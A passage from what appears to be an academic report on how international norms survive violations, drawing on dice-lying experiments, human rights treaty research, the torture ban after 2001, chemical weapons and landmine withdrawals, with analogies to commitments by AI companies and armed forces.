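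News of violations could have this effect because people may conclude that they won't be punished, or because they may be willing to comply only if others do. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, isolated the second reason by removing any possibility of punishment. Their 466 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid them in Swiss francs according to the number reported, except that a six earned nothing. No one could identify an individual liar, but an honest group should report each number about equally often, so the researchers could measure lying by the surplus of fives.

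After the first roll, some participants learned what others had reported. Diekmann and colleagues explained in an earlier talk on the preventive effect of ignorance that some of these participants saw results from a previous study, while others saw those of their own group of 14 to 16 people. A control group saw no results. Everyone then rolled again, and those who had seen evidence of lying lied more than the control group. Fear of punishment could not explain the difference, because lying was not punished.

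The effect was modest, and Rauhut reports that the increase in lying was not statistically significant in a later replication by Kroher and Wolbring. Popitz had assumed that people underestimate how often others break norms, and Rauhut asked what happens to those who overestimate it.

He put 240 students into groups of ten, and each student rolled a die twelve times in each of four paid rounds. Some estimated what the rest of their group would report, with a bonus for accuracy, and then saw the actual figures. Others made estimates but did not see the figures. Among students who underestimated the lying, about 13 percent lied without the information and 26 percent lied with it. Among those who overestimated it, 56 percent lied without the information and 22 percent lied with it. The two effects largely cancelled out, so across all participants the information made no significant difference.

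At face value, these figures imply that publishing the true rate increases lying only if more than about 73 percent of people underestimate it. But Rauhut did not assign people their beliefs. Those who expected more lying also lied far more at the start, perhaps because they assumed others were like themselves. He also sorted people by the beliefs they held in each round, and after the first round the informed participants had already seen some results. The students he compared may therefore have differed in other ways, so although the reversal is plausible, its size is uncertain.

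Opp adds that exposing violations can strengthen a norm even when people had underestimated how common they were. News that many subway passengers travel without paying may tempt others to do the same, but news of widespread sexual abuse of children by clergy, which became a major scandal in 2009 and 2010, made people more determined to stop it. Opp suggests that the difference depends on how useful people think the norm is. He uses these cases to illustrate a model and has not measured the effect.

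If he is right, much depends on whether people regard a rule about AI as a formality or as protection. News that a company skipped a safety test and nothing happened might make the test look pointless. If the company's system caused serious harm, news of the skipped test would probably lead to demands for stricter testing.

### The dilemma for monitors

Publicity is one of the main tools for upholding norms that no court enforces. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how, after states signed the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross collected and published information about violations to pressure the violators. Anyone who monitors a norm faces a dilemma, though, because such reports also show others how common violations are, and Popitz's argument suggests that this may encourage them to break the norm too.

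The decision rule from the first section shows when publicity backfires. There, a chance of discovery (p) of 0.3 and a loss of reputation (r) of 15 contributed p·r = 4.5 to compliance. Suppose a new monitoring body doubles p to 0.6. If r stays at 15, the contribution rises to 9. But if the body's reports show that violations are common, and r falls to 6 because violations no longer shock people, the contribution falls to 3.6. Doubling p helps only if r stays above 7.5, half its former value.

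The dilemma is mildest when violations are rare. A report that names one offender among 50 states puts pressure on the offender and reassures the others. If 30 of the 50 are offenders, an honest report will almost inevitably give the others an excuse to violate the norm too. Keeping quiet is also risky, because it lowers every state's chance of being found out, and a later leak would damage both the norm and the monitor's credibility.

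The effect of publishing violations may also depend on what else monitors report. Rauhut describes a study in which households learned whether they used more or less energy than their neighbours. Heavy users cut their consumption, while light users increased theirs when the message did not praise them. Monitors could likewise name the companies that ran their tests as well as those that did not. They could also report how others reacted to a violation, since people draw a different lesson from a breach that led to protests or lost contracts than from one that everybody ignored.

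In an arms race, publicity may do more good than Popitz feared. Rivals who cannot see into one another's laboratories have reason to suspect the worst, and each may skip precautions because it believes the others already have. If so, they resemble the students who overestimated how common lying was, and accurate information would make them more likely to comply. Whether AI developers and armed forces overestimate or underestimate one another's violations therefore matters for the design of inspections, but the dice experiments cannot show which they do.

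### From students to states and companies

In the experiments, individuals made repeated, low-stakes decisions among strangers, whereas a norm on frontier AI may depend on five or six companies. Among five companies, one is 20 percent and two are 40 percent, so a tipping point of 25 percent can't be applied exactly. With so few companies, a single company's decision can determine whether the norm holds.

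Some actors also influence a person more than others do, and Granovetter's model can give friends more weight than strangers. In his example, a person will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of 100 people have done so. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the rioters and each friend counts twice, the perceived share rises from 48 to 52.5 percent, and the person joins. A leading AI developer probably gives extra weight to its closest rival in the same way, so one breach by that rival could matter more than several by smaller firms.

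States and large companies are also much easier to identify than the students who rolled dice. They have to deal with the same partners for years, and they can explain violations, punish them or negotiate over them. This should make them slower than the students to copy violations. But they may lose far more than the few francs the students stood to lose if they comply while a rival does not.

Finnemore and Sikkink caution that it is difficult to generalize from individual psychology to states, although they note that campaigners often direct their criticism at individual leaders. Inside an organization, the official who feels ashamed of a violation may not be the one who decides whether to repeat it. The experiments therefore make it likely that actors respond to what they believe others are doing, but they give no reliable figure for how many AI companies would have to defect before the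 rest followed.

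## Human rights: whether promises that nobody enforces change behaviour

Most governments have signed treaties against torture, arbitrary imprisonment and political murder, and many of them commit these abuses anyway. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that 81 percent of states, and 78 percent of democracies, violated the United Nations (UN) Convention against Torture in the year they ratified it. Other governments seldom penalize violators. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) points out that a country's abuse of its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little reason to police it.

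Researchers have far more data on human rights treaties than on promises about AI, and they have used it to study whether a promise can change the behaviour of a government that never meant to keep it.

### How an insincere promise can bind

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who argues in public has to appeal to a general principle, because an audience will not accept "this is good for me" as a reason. Even if he picks the principle only because it suits him, he looks like an opportunist if he drops it later. A principle that fits his interests too neatly also arouses suspicion, so he may have to choose one that partly goes against them. A large AI company might call for mandatory safety tests because the expense would hurt smaller rivals, and then find it awkward to ask for an exemption when its own model is behind schedule.

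The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described a similar trap for states, which he called rhetorical entrapment. In the 1990s several members of the European Union expected to lose farm subsidies and regional funds if poorer countries from central and eastern Europe joined. But the members had declared for decades that their community was open to all European democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted these declarations to the reluctant governments, which could not openly oppose the poorer countries' admission without damaging their standing. Eight of the countries joined in 2004. The reluctant members still won concessions, since the newcomers received full farm payments only after several years and most of the old members initially kept their labour markets closed to workers from the new member states.

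Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink applied this kind of reasoning to governments that abuse human rights. Their spiral model, published in 1999, has five phases:

1. Repression: the government abuses people, and the opposition is too weak to do much about it.
2. Denial: campaigners abroad publicize the abuse, and the government rejects their criticism as interference in its internal affairs.
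3. Tactical concessions: to win back aid or quieten critics, the government releases some prisoners or signs a declaration. It doesn't intend to change, but groups at home gain some room to organize.
4. Prescriptive status: the government ratifies treaties, writes the norms into national law and stops disputing that they apply to it, although violations may continue.
5. Consistent behaviour: officials follow the norms as a matter of routine.

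Brunsson and Krasner explained why a gap between words and deeds can last indefinitely. In the spiral model, the gap is a stage, and people at home and abroad can use it to push the government further. But a government can also stop at the third phase or slip back. In 2013 the three scholars acknowledged that they had explained too little about how governments move from commitment to compliance.

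### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every European country signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept eastern Europe's postwar borders. In return they accepted passages on human rights, including one that confirmed people's right to know and act upon their rights. The document was a political declaration with no court or penalty to enforce it, and it endorsed non-intervention, so Soviet leaders probably thought they were risking little. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, including the human rights passages.

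In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents in Moscow founded a group to monitor whether their government was keeping the promises it had made in the Helsinki Final Act. They collected complaints from political prisoners, religious believers and people the state would not let emigrate, and addressed their reports to the governments that had signed the Act. Within a year dissidents had founded similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, Havel and the other signatories of the petition Charter 77 cited the Final Act and two UN covenants that their government had ratified. The states that signed the Act had also agreed to meet again, and Western diplomats could raise individual cases at those meetings.

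In terms of the spiral model, the Soviet government had made a tactical concession. Dissidents could now ask the authorities to honour a text that the authorities had published, which was harder to dismiss as treason than a demand for a new political system. The authorities still punished them. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still active and free, and they disbanded it. The Final Act would have looked like a failure to anyone who judged it that year by Soviet conduct.

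Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, let Orlov leave the country and freed many other political prisoners, and in 1989 communist rule collapsed across most of eastern Europe. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that governments tend to make empty commitments of this kind, but activists can use them to bring about political change. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) cites his study of Helsinki as a forerunner of its own argument.

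The Helsinki Final Act's influence on the monitors is easier to accept than its influence on the fall of communist governments in 1989. The monitors took their name, their text and part of their audience from the Act, and the police are unlikely to have pursued them so hard if their reports had been harmless. But economic decline and Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops also help explain why the governments fell. Communists lost power in Albania too, a couple of years later, although it had refused to take part in the Helsinki conference.

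### Whether governments that ratify behave better

Hathaway collected data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better records than those that had not, but many of the worst offenders had ratified too. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47 percent of those near the top of her genocide scale.

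She then asked whether countries that had ratified did better than their wealth, level of democracy, wars, population and previous record would predict. She found no treaty whose members reliably did better. Most of the differences for UN treaties were too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the Genocide Convention had worse records than expected only when she allowed for fixed differences between countries, and members of the torture convention only when she did not, so both findings are fragile. Hathaway warned that members might look worse because countries with bad records are keener to ratify, or because outsiders learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

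She still thought that a treaty might sometimes do harm. A government that ratifies a treaty states a position as well as accepting an obligation. If others reward the statement and seldom check the government's conduct, ratification can reduce the pressure for expensive reforms. She did find some evidence that ratification went with better human rights practices in full democracies.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called their version of this argument the paradox of empty promises. They agree that governments often ratify treaties for the sake of appearance, and suggest that some then use ratification to hide worse repression. But widespread ratification also makes human rights look like a standard that every state should meet, and campaigners can hold any government to that standard, even one that has not ratified.

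To test both claims, they graded 153 states for each year from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale of political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They counted how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified, and how many international non-governmental organizations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. The table gives their model's estimate of the chance that an otherwise average state practised widespread repression, the middle level of the scale. States with strong NGO links are those with more memberships than three-quarters of the sample.

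| Type of state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |

In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's study, states that had ratified more human rights treaties tended to be more repressive, while states with more links to NGOs tended to be less so. The NGO finding is more robust. When they gave each year its own baseline and left out past repression, the estimated harm from treaties halved and was no longer statistically significant, but the benefit from NGO links remained. Almost every state ratified more treaties over time, so the number of treaties partly measures the date. The study is therefore better evidence that ratification alone did not help than that it made governments more repressive.

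### Why autocrats sign the torture convention

Signatories could also have bad records because the same party politics that leads some dictatorships to sign the convention also leads to more torture. James Vreeland argued in 2008 that torture is more common in dictatorships that allow several parties than in those that allow none. In his account, few people dare to do anything that would get them tortured when a ruler tolerates no opposition, but where parties exist, some people test the limits and are tortured for it. The parties can also press the ruler for concessions, and signing the convention is an easy one to make.

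Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report that autocracies with a record of violations are more likely to join human rights agreements, and that joining has at best a small effect on their conduct. Their earlier model treated signing the Convention against Torture as a threat to the opposition. The convention requires member states to prosecute or extradite torturers, so a ruler who signs it and keeps torturing will be in greater danger if he loses power. In the model, accepting that danger shows his opponents that he will do whatever it takes to stay. They found that autocrats who signed faced less opposition and lasted longer in office. That would also fit Vreeland's account, since an opposition that has just won a concession may be quieter for a while.

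In both accounts, the motive is domestic. That is probably right, because researchers who looked for extra aid, trade agreements or praise after ratification found almost none.

Rulers can also misjudge the danger of ratifying a treaty. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988. Simmons (2009) notes in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that Pinochet did not foresee that later governments would use it against him. When he visited London in 1998, Spain asked for his extradition. Britain's highest court held that he could face charges for torture, but only for acts committed after the convention had come to bind all three countries. Britain eventually sent him home on grounds of ill health.

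### What people inside a country can do with a treaty

Simmons, whose work on the IMF treaty started the dispute described in the first section, argues that human rights treaties work through domestic politics, and that scholars were wrong to look for enforcement by other governments. In her account, a treaty can put a reform on the government's agenda, give judges grounds for a ruling and encourage people to organize. Whether they organize depends on how much they value the right and how likely they are to win it.

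Suppose a new right is worth 2 to the citizens of a stable democracy, who already have most rights, 6 to people in a half-democratic country and 10 to people in a dictatorship. Their chances of winning it are 80, 50 and 5 percent respectively. The expected gains are then 1.6, 3 and 0.5, so people in the half-democratic country have the most reason to act.

Her statistics fit this pattern. She found that ratifying treaties on civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights improved practice on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She added case studies, including ones on campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel, because correlations alone could not show how a treaty had worked.

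In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) also tested whether a treaty changes what citizens expect of their government. Between 2005 and 2011 she asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the torture convention outlawed such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggested that people who knew of the commitment expected their government to keep it. They may have cared about the promise, or they may just have taken the ban as a sign that the abuse was serious. People who support the rules in a survey also may not be willing to protest when their government breaks them.

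Simmons's positive average is unusual. According to the research group Global Strategy Lab, a review of the quantitative studies of treaties of every kind found measurable progress only from trade and finance treaties. In an interview about the review, Nautilus reported that enforcement mechanisms appeared to be the only feature that made other treaties more effective.

An average near zero could still hide gains in some countries and losses in others. According to *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?*, ratification was more likely to bring improvement in countries that were more democratic or whose citizens took part in more international NGOs. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, it had no effect or was sometimes associated with more violations. This agrees with Simmons about autocracies but not about stable democracies, where she expects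 little change.

### Whether monitors have become stricter

A review of many studies also can't correct an error that most of them share. Researchers usually take their repression scores from the annual reports of monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Those scores showed no improvement in human rights practices over 35 years. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that practices had improved and that the monitors' standards had changed. In a passage quoted in Moore's *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, Fariss explains that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse than they used to.

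Suppose police in some country torture 100 people in 1980 and monitors learn of 30. In 2010 the police torture 60 people and monitors learn of 42. Torture has fallen by 40 percent, but recorded cases have risen by 40 percent. To correct for this, Fariss built a statistical model in which the standard used in the annual reports can change from year to year. He anchored the model with records of mass killings and other extreme events, which he considered more consistent over time.

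Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had anticipated part of this problem. For 14 countries, they compared what the State Department wrote about torture three years before and three years after the country ratified the torture convention, and saw no systematic increase. But by their own figures, the text grew longer for 11 of the 14 countries, and its average length rose from about 260 words to 550. Worse repression does not explain this well, because the text grew for all eight countries whose repression score was the same at both dates. Ratification may not have caused the growth either, since the reports may have been getting longer for every country, but a longer report still gives a researcher more abuses to score.

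The result reverses when the data account for the changing standard. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* reports that states that ratified treaties showed more respect for human rights. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, suspect that positive results in the newer research come from a failure to allow for long-term trends. If human rights conditions improve almost everywhere while ratifications accumulate, respect for rights and ratifications will rise together even if treaties have no effect. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute that the standard changed at all, and Fariss has answered them line by line.

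The dispute leaves no firm estimate of ratification's average effect. But it weakens the claim that ratification makes governments more repressive, because stricter monitoring could produce the same pattern.

### Groups, courts and reliable information

Researchers agree more about where a promise is likely to help. One condition is that people can organize around it, as the dissidents in Moscow did and as Simmons's theory requires. However, a government that lets its citizens join international NGOs probably represses them less to begin with, so Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's count of memberships may partly measure how open a country is. Governments can also destroy the groups that organize around a promise, as the Soviet authorities nearly did. In an AI company, employees may be best placed to use a promise because they can see whether the company keeps it, but they also depend on the company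 for their jobs.

Whether a treaty changes behaviour also depends on courts. Dancy and Sikkink (2012) found that countries with specific treaty commitments had much more domestic human rights litigation. *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* reports that the torture convention improved the protection of rights under leaders who were secure in office, but had no effect under insecure ones. A leader desperate to keep power will use repression regardless of what courts may do later, while a secure leader has more reason to worry about a lawsuit. International courts can add to the pressure. According to a summary on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Angie García Atehortúa (2024) argue that states comply more with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights when it demands regular reports, involves NGOs and holds hearings.

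The result for secure leaders is hard to reconcile with Simmons's expectation that treaties matter most in countries in transition, where leaders are often insecure. Courts that can rule against a government tend to exist where the government already accepts some limits, so they may be a sign of restraint as much as a cause of it. A court that can impose penalties is also a form of enforcement, so its success is weak evidence about promises that no court can enforce.

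Groups and courts both need reliable information, and governments adapt to being watched. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, model a regime that decides whether to repress activists and whether to hide it. When hiding becomes easier, the regime hides more of its repression and has more reason to repress, so visible repression can fall while total repression rises. They found that visible and hidden repression moved in opposite directions under Brazil's military regime, which instructed its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". A regime that hides torture evidently still expects open torture to harm its interests, but its victims may be no better off.

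Titova and colleagues estimate that visible repression in Russia rose between 2020 and 2025 while total repression stayed close to its maximum. The regime may have hidden more of it in the earlier years, particularly before the invasion of Ukraine. These estimates depend on the model and on opinion polls about activists, which are hard to trust in an authoritarian state. The model also lends some support to Fariss. In it, recorded repression can rise while the total falls if monitors get better at uncovering abuse, because hiding it becomes harder.

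Governments can respond to monitoring by changing what they show as well as what they hide. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, argues that states monitored by the UN Human Rights Council strategically adopt some visible accountability measures to signal that they intend to comply. An AI company under scrutiny could likewise publish longer test reports without testing any better. Such measures might be tactical concessions that campaigners can build on, or the window dressing that Hathaway feared, and outsiders usually can't tell which when the measures are announced.

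## When violations weaken a norm and when they do not

Between 2013 and 2018 the Syrian government repeatedly used chemical weapons, yet no country left the treaty that bans them. In 2025 five European countries gave notice that they would leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, although nobody had accused them of laying any. A norm can evidently survive many violations or lose support without any, and scholars disagree about what determines whether it weakens.

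### Rival accounts of erosion

The people who write a norm can't foresee every situation it might cover, so others argue about what it requires. In an application dispute, the parties accept the norm and argue about whether or how it applies to a case. In a validity dispute, at least one of them rejects the norm itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect application disputes to leave a norm intact or make it clearer, and validity disputes to weaken it over time.

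One example is the responsibility to protect, a norm that UN members adopted in 2005. It obliges each state to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and obliges other states to step in if it fails. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the military government refused foreign help, the French foreign minister proposed invoking the norm. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute clarified that the norm does not usually cover natural disasters.

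Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes about how to apply a norm when it is vague than when it is precise, and more when it requires action than when it only forbids something. A promise to keep people in control of weapons is vague and requires action. Armies will probably argue endlessly about what it requires, even if they all intend to keep it.

Their other example is whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling, with exceptions for research and for indigenous communities. Environmental groups had helped secure the required three-quarters majority by encouraging developing countries that did no whaling to join the commission. The United States threatened countries that kept whaling with sanctions, and by the end of the 1980s commercial whaling had stopped. But countries later went from disputing how to apply the ban to disputing whether there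 should be one. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the distinction on six cases. Four were recent: torture, the responsibility to protect, the duty to prosecute that underlies the International Criminal Court, and whaling. The other two were privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy merchants, and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only their application, as long as the dispute did not become permanent. In the recent cases, whether challengers turned against the norm itself depended on how fair they thought international institutions' procedures were. In the two historical cases, it depended on how powerful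 the challengers were.

Whaling nations outvoted by newly recruited members had an obvious reason to think the procedure unfair. But cause and effect are hard to establish, because a government may start attacking a norm's validity only after it has decided to break with the norm. In that case, the attack is a symptom of the norm's erosion.

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn put more weight on punishment, arguing in 2012 that a norm starts to erode when nobody punishes a violation. Others then follow the violator, until people no longer regard the new practice as a violation. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they add that challengers succeed when they are stronger than the norm's defenders. A precise norm in a changing environment is then likely to disappear altogether, while a vague norm in a stable environment is more likely to survive in a limited form.

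On this account, precision makes violations of a norm easier to recognize and leaves less to argue about, but a precise norm cannot be reinterpreted to fit new circumstances. A promise to run one particular safety test on AI models would be easy to check but might be useless two years later.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that talk of norms dying is mistaken. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm requiring a declaration of war. In their view, each had become obsolete, changed, or been replaced by another norm. They argue that norms are resilient because they belong to larger structures of rules, and that a norm can survive even a high rate of violation.

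Their conclusion depends partly on their definition, since they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form. By that standard, a ban on torture that allowed waterboarding would count as modified, even though it would no longer protect prisoners from waterboarding. Their point about larger structures is more useful. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (Lantis and Wunderlich, 2018) compares the norm of nuclear disarmament, which is part of an elaborate treaty system, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which stands largely alone. Its results suggest that belonging to a cluster of related norms can help a norm last. Most norms about AI have few related norms to support them so far.

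A norm can also lose its force without being violated. Zoltán Búzás has studied governments that follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In August 2010 the French interior ministry told local officials to clear illegal camps, starting with those of the Roma, a minority that has long suffered discrimination. When the order leaked, the ministry replaced it with one that did not mention the Roma. The expulsions continued, and the European Commission did not pursue a case for discrimination.

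Japan's whaling also fits his account. For about three decades, Japan hunted whales under the research exception and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific purposes. When Japan left the commission in 2019, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and killed fewer whales. Its conduct was therefore closer to the ban's purpose after it openly rejected the ban than while it was evading it.

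### Torture after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held at least 119 prisoners in a secret programme and tortured many of them. *Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) describes how government lawyers defended harsh interrogation by saying that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, defining torture very narrowly, and claiming that the president could override the laws against it. The government withdrew the lawyers' memos in 2004, but the abuse continued in secret prisons until late 2007. Throughout, officials insisted that the United States did not torture.

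In *Norm regress*, McKeown describes key members of the Bush administration as revisionists who set out to reshape the norm against torture, and he writes of its "slow death". He argued elsewhere that any public challenge makes a norm less salient, even if its defenders undo much of the damage. Christopher Kutz concluded in 2014 that the norm was probably dead in American policy. *How Norms Die* (2014), a reply to Kutz in *Ethics & International Affairs*, says the best evidence for this was that most Americans told pollsters they accepted torture in some circumstances.

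McKeown and Kutz wrote mainly about the United States. Schmidt and Sikkink asked what happened to the norm elsewhere, and judged it by the four signs of robustness described in the first section. States still accepted the norm in words. More than 40 ratified the Convention against Torture after 2000, and none withdrew. Ten of the new members refused to recognize the committee that monitors the treaty, compared with five of the more than 120 earlier ones. But 26 countries lodged formal objections to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty, something few had done before.

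Schmidt and Sikkink studied reactions through American diplomatic cables, published by WikiLeaks in 2010 and 2011, in which officials spoke more frankly than in public. Dutch officials raised the treatment of detainees at every bilateral discussion of human rights for a year. Worries about what would happen to prisoners delayed the deployment of Dutch troops to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Britain began requiring a request for every American intelligence flight across its territory so that it could judge whether it risked complicity in unlawful acts.

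Other governments used American practices to excuse their own. Sudan borrowed the idea of "illegal combatants". After an alleged coup attempt in 2014, Comoros subjected detainees to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques". When an American official protested about torture in The Gambia, the speaker of its parliament pointed to Guantanamo Bay. But China, Iran, Syria and others that cited American abuses at the UN argued only that the United States had no right to criticize them, and none of them said that torture was acceptable.

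The evidence on compliance is the most troubling. The average torture score for all countries stayed roughly flat after 2000. But forty governments helped the CIA by seizing people, hosting prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. Before 2001 their record was statistically indistinguishable from that of other countries. Afterwards it became worse, though not among the democracies in the group. Schmidt and Sikkink think these governments took working with the CIA as permission to torture.

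These scores come from the same annual reports that Fariss criticized. Schmidt and Sikkink reply that a stricter standard would affect all countries alike in a given year. They also think publicity about the CIA programme did not lead monitors to look harder at its partners, because most of the increase in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe, while the best-known inquiry concerned European ones. This answers only part of the objection, because countries such as Yemen and Algeria were fighting armed Islamists, which could explain both why they worked with the CIA and why they tortured more people.

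Implementation continued to spread, and the number of states with standing invitations to UN human rights investigators rose from two in 1999 to 94 by 2011. Schmidt and Sikkink found that states resisted American policy most where officials expected courts or voters to hold them to account. That expectation was reasonable. In 2009 an Italian court convicted two Italians and, in their absence, 23 Americans of kidnapping a man whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, where he was tortured. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland and others for their part in the CIA programme.

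These officials were responding to the prospect of later punishment, which is one term in the first section's decision rule. The case is therefore good evidence that a norm can support enforcement, but weaker evidence that the norm would have held without enforcement. The failure to punish anyone senior in the United States may have had the opposite effect. The record of the CIA's undemocratic partners fits Panke and Petersohn's account fairly well.

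The case also shows that a dispute over a norm's application can be hard to tell from a dispute over its validity. American lawyers appeared to argue only about what counted as torture and whom the rules protected. But the ban allows no exceptions, so a claim that the president may authorize torture contradicts the ban itself. Schmidt and Sikkink therefore call the policy a covert attack on the norm's validity. If careful observers can classify the same dispute differently, the distinction is of limited use for predicting what will happen to a norm.

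Whether a violation weakens a norm may depend partly on who settles disputes over what counts as a violation. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that nobody can simply observe a violation, because an institution first has to apply the norm to the facts and label the conduct. The UN Committee against Torture found that both Israel and the United States had broken the ban on torture, and in 2008 it issued a general comment that restated the ban as absolute. Such rulings can also create loopholes. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that five British interrogation methods used in Northern Ireland were inhuman and degrading but not torture, and the American lawyers cited that judgment in 2002.

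### Chemical weapons

In 1899 several governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas, before any army had such shells. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and claimed that the rule covered only shells. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the First World War. Even so, states banned its use again in 1925, and a 1993 convention also forbade making or keeping chemical weapons.

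Richard Price argued in the 1990s that the taboo survived such breaches because people had come to regard gas as a distinct and uncivilized kind of weapon. Many other weapons are as cruel, so cruelty alone cannot explain why gas is forbidden. Others credit deterrence, because armies feared being gassed in return. Price and Tannenwald reply in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone does not explain why states refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons. For example, Japan had almost no way to retaliate against American cities, but the United States did not use gas against the Japanese troops defending islands, even though American forces suffered heavy casualties taking them.

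Chemical attacks in Syria severely strained the taboo against chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead and threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under an agreement between the United States and Russia. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites.

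By mid-2013, Syria's civil war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all of them with conventional weapons. The United States had not threatened to bomb Syria over those deaths, but it did threaten to over a much smaller number of deaths from gas. That difference is some of the clearest evidence that the norm against chemical weapons shaped how other states behaved.

But they reacted to only a few attacks. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend, two researchers in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria by early 2019 and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. Most involved chlorine, and these attacks are harder to prove because chlorine is widely used in industry and disperses quickly. Only about one attack in a hundred led to a military threat or strike. Syrian commanders could reasonably conclude that they risked retaliation only when an attack killed many people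 at once and was caught on camera.

Members of the convention also strengthened the body that monitors it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Until 2018 its inspectors normally said only whether someone had used chemical weapons. That June the members allowed them to name the culprit, over Russia's opposition. The OPCW has since attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including the one in Douma, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. The OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites were linked to the old programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

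Violations have also spread beyond Syria. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and in 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that such use had become widespread. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a tear gas that police may lawfully use but that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say who had used it, because that was outside its mandate for these visits. In 2025, the United States also accused the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons in 2024.

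Panke and Petersohn's account explains this spread better than rival accounts. If more than 300 attacks bring only a handful of serious responses, other armies learn that small-scale use is fairly safe. But the violators still deny what they do. Russia rejects the accusations and accuses Ukraine in turn, and Sudan's government also denied the charge. No government has claimed that armies should be free to use gas. In 2023, other members voted Russia off the OPCW's governing council, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared stockpiles that year. Compliance has weakened, but the other three signs of robustness remain fairly strong.

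### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine treaty had about 165 members in March 2025, when the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving it. Finland followed in April. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. At least three of the five have announced plans to produce mines.

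Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Its withdrawal, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in March 2025. The convention still has more than 100 members, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states met in Laos in autumn 2026 to discuss it.

The ministers who proposed leaving the landmine treaty said that their countries would still respect the laws of war and protect civilians. They argued that their countries' security had changed too much for them to remain bound by the treaty, not that mines are harmless or that the ban was wrong for everyone. Their argument falls between an application dispute and a validity dispute, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory doesn't clearly predict what follows from it.

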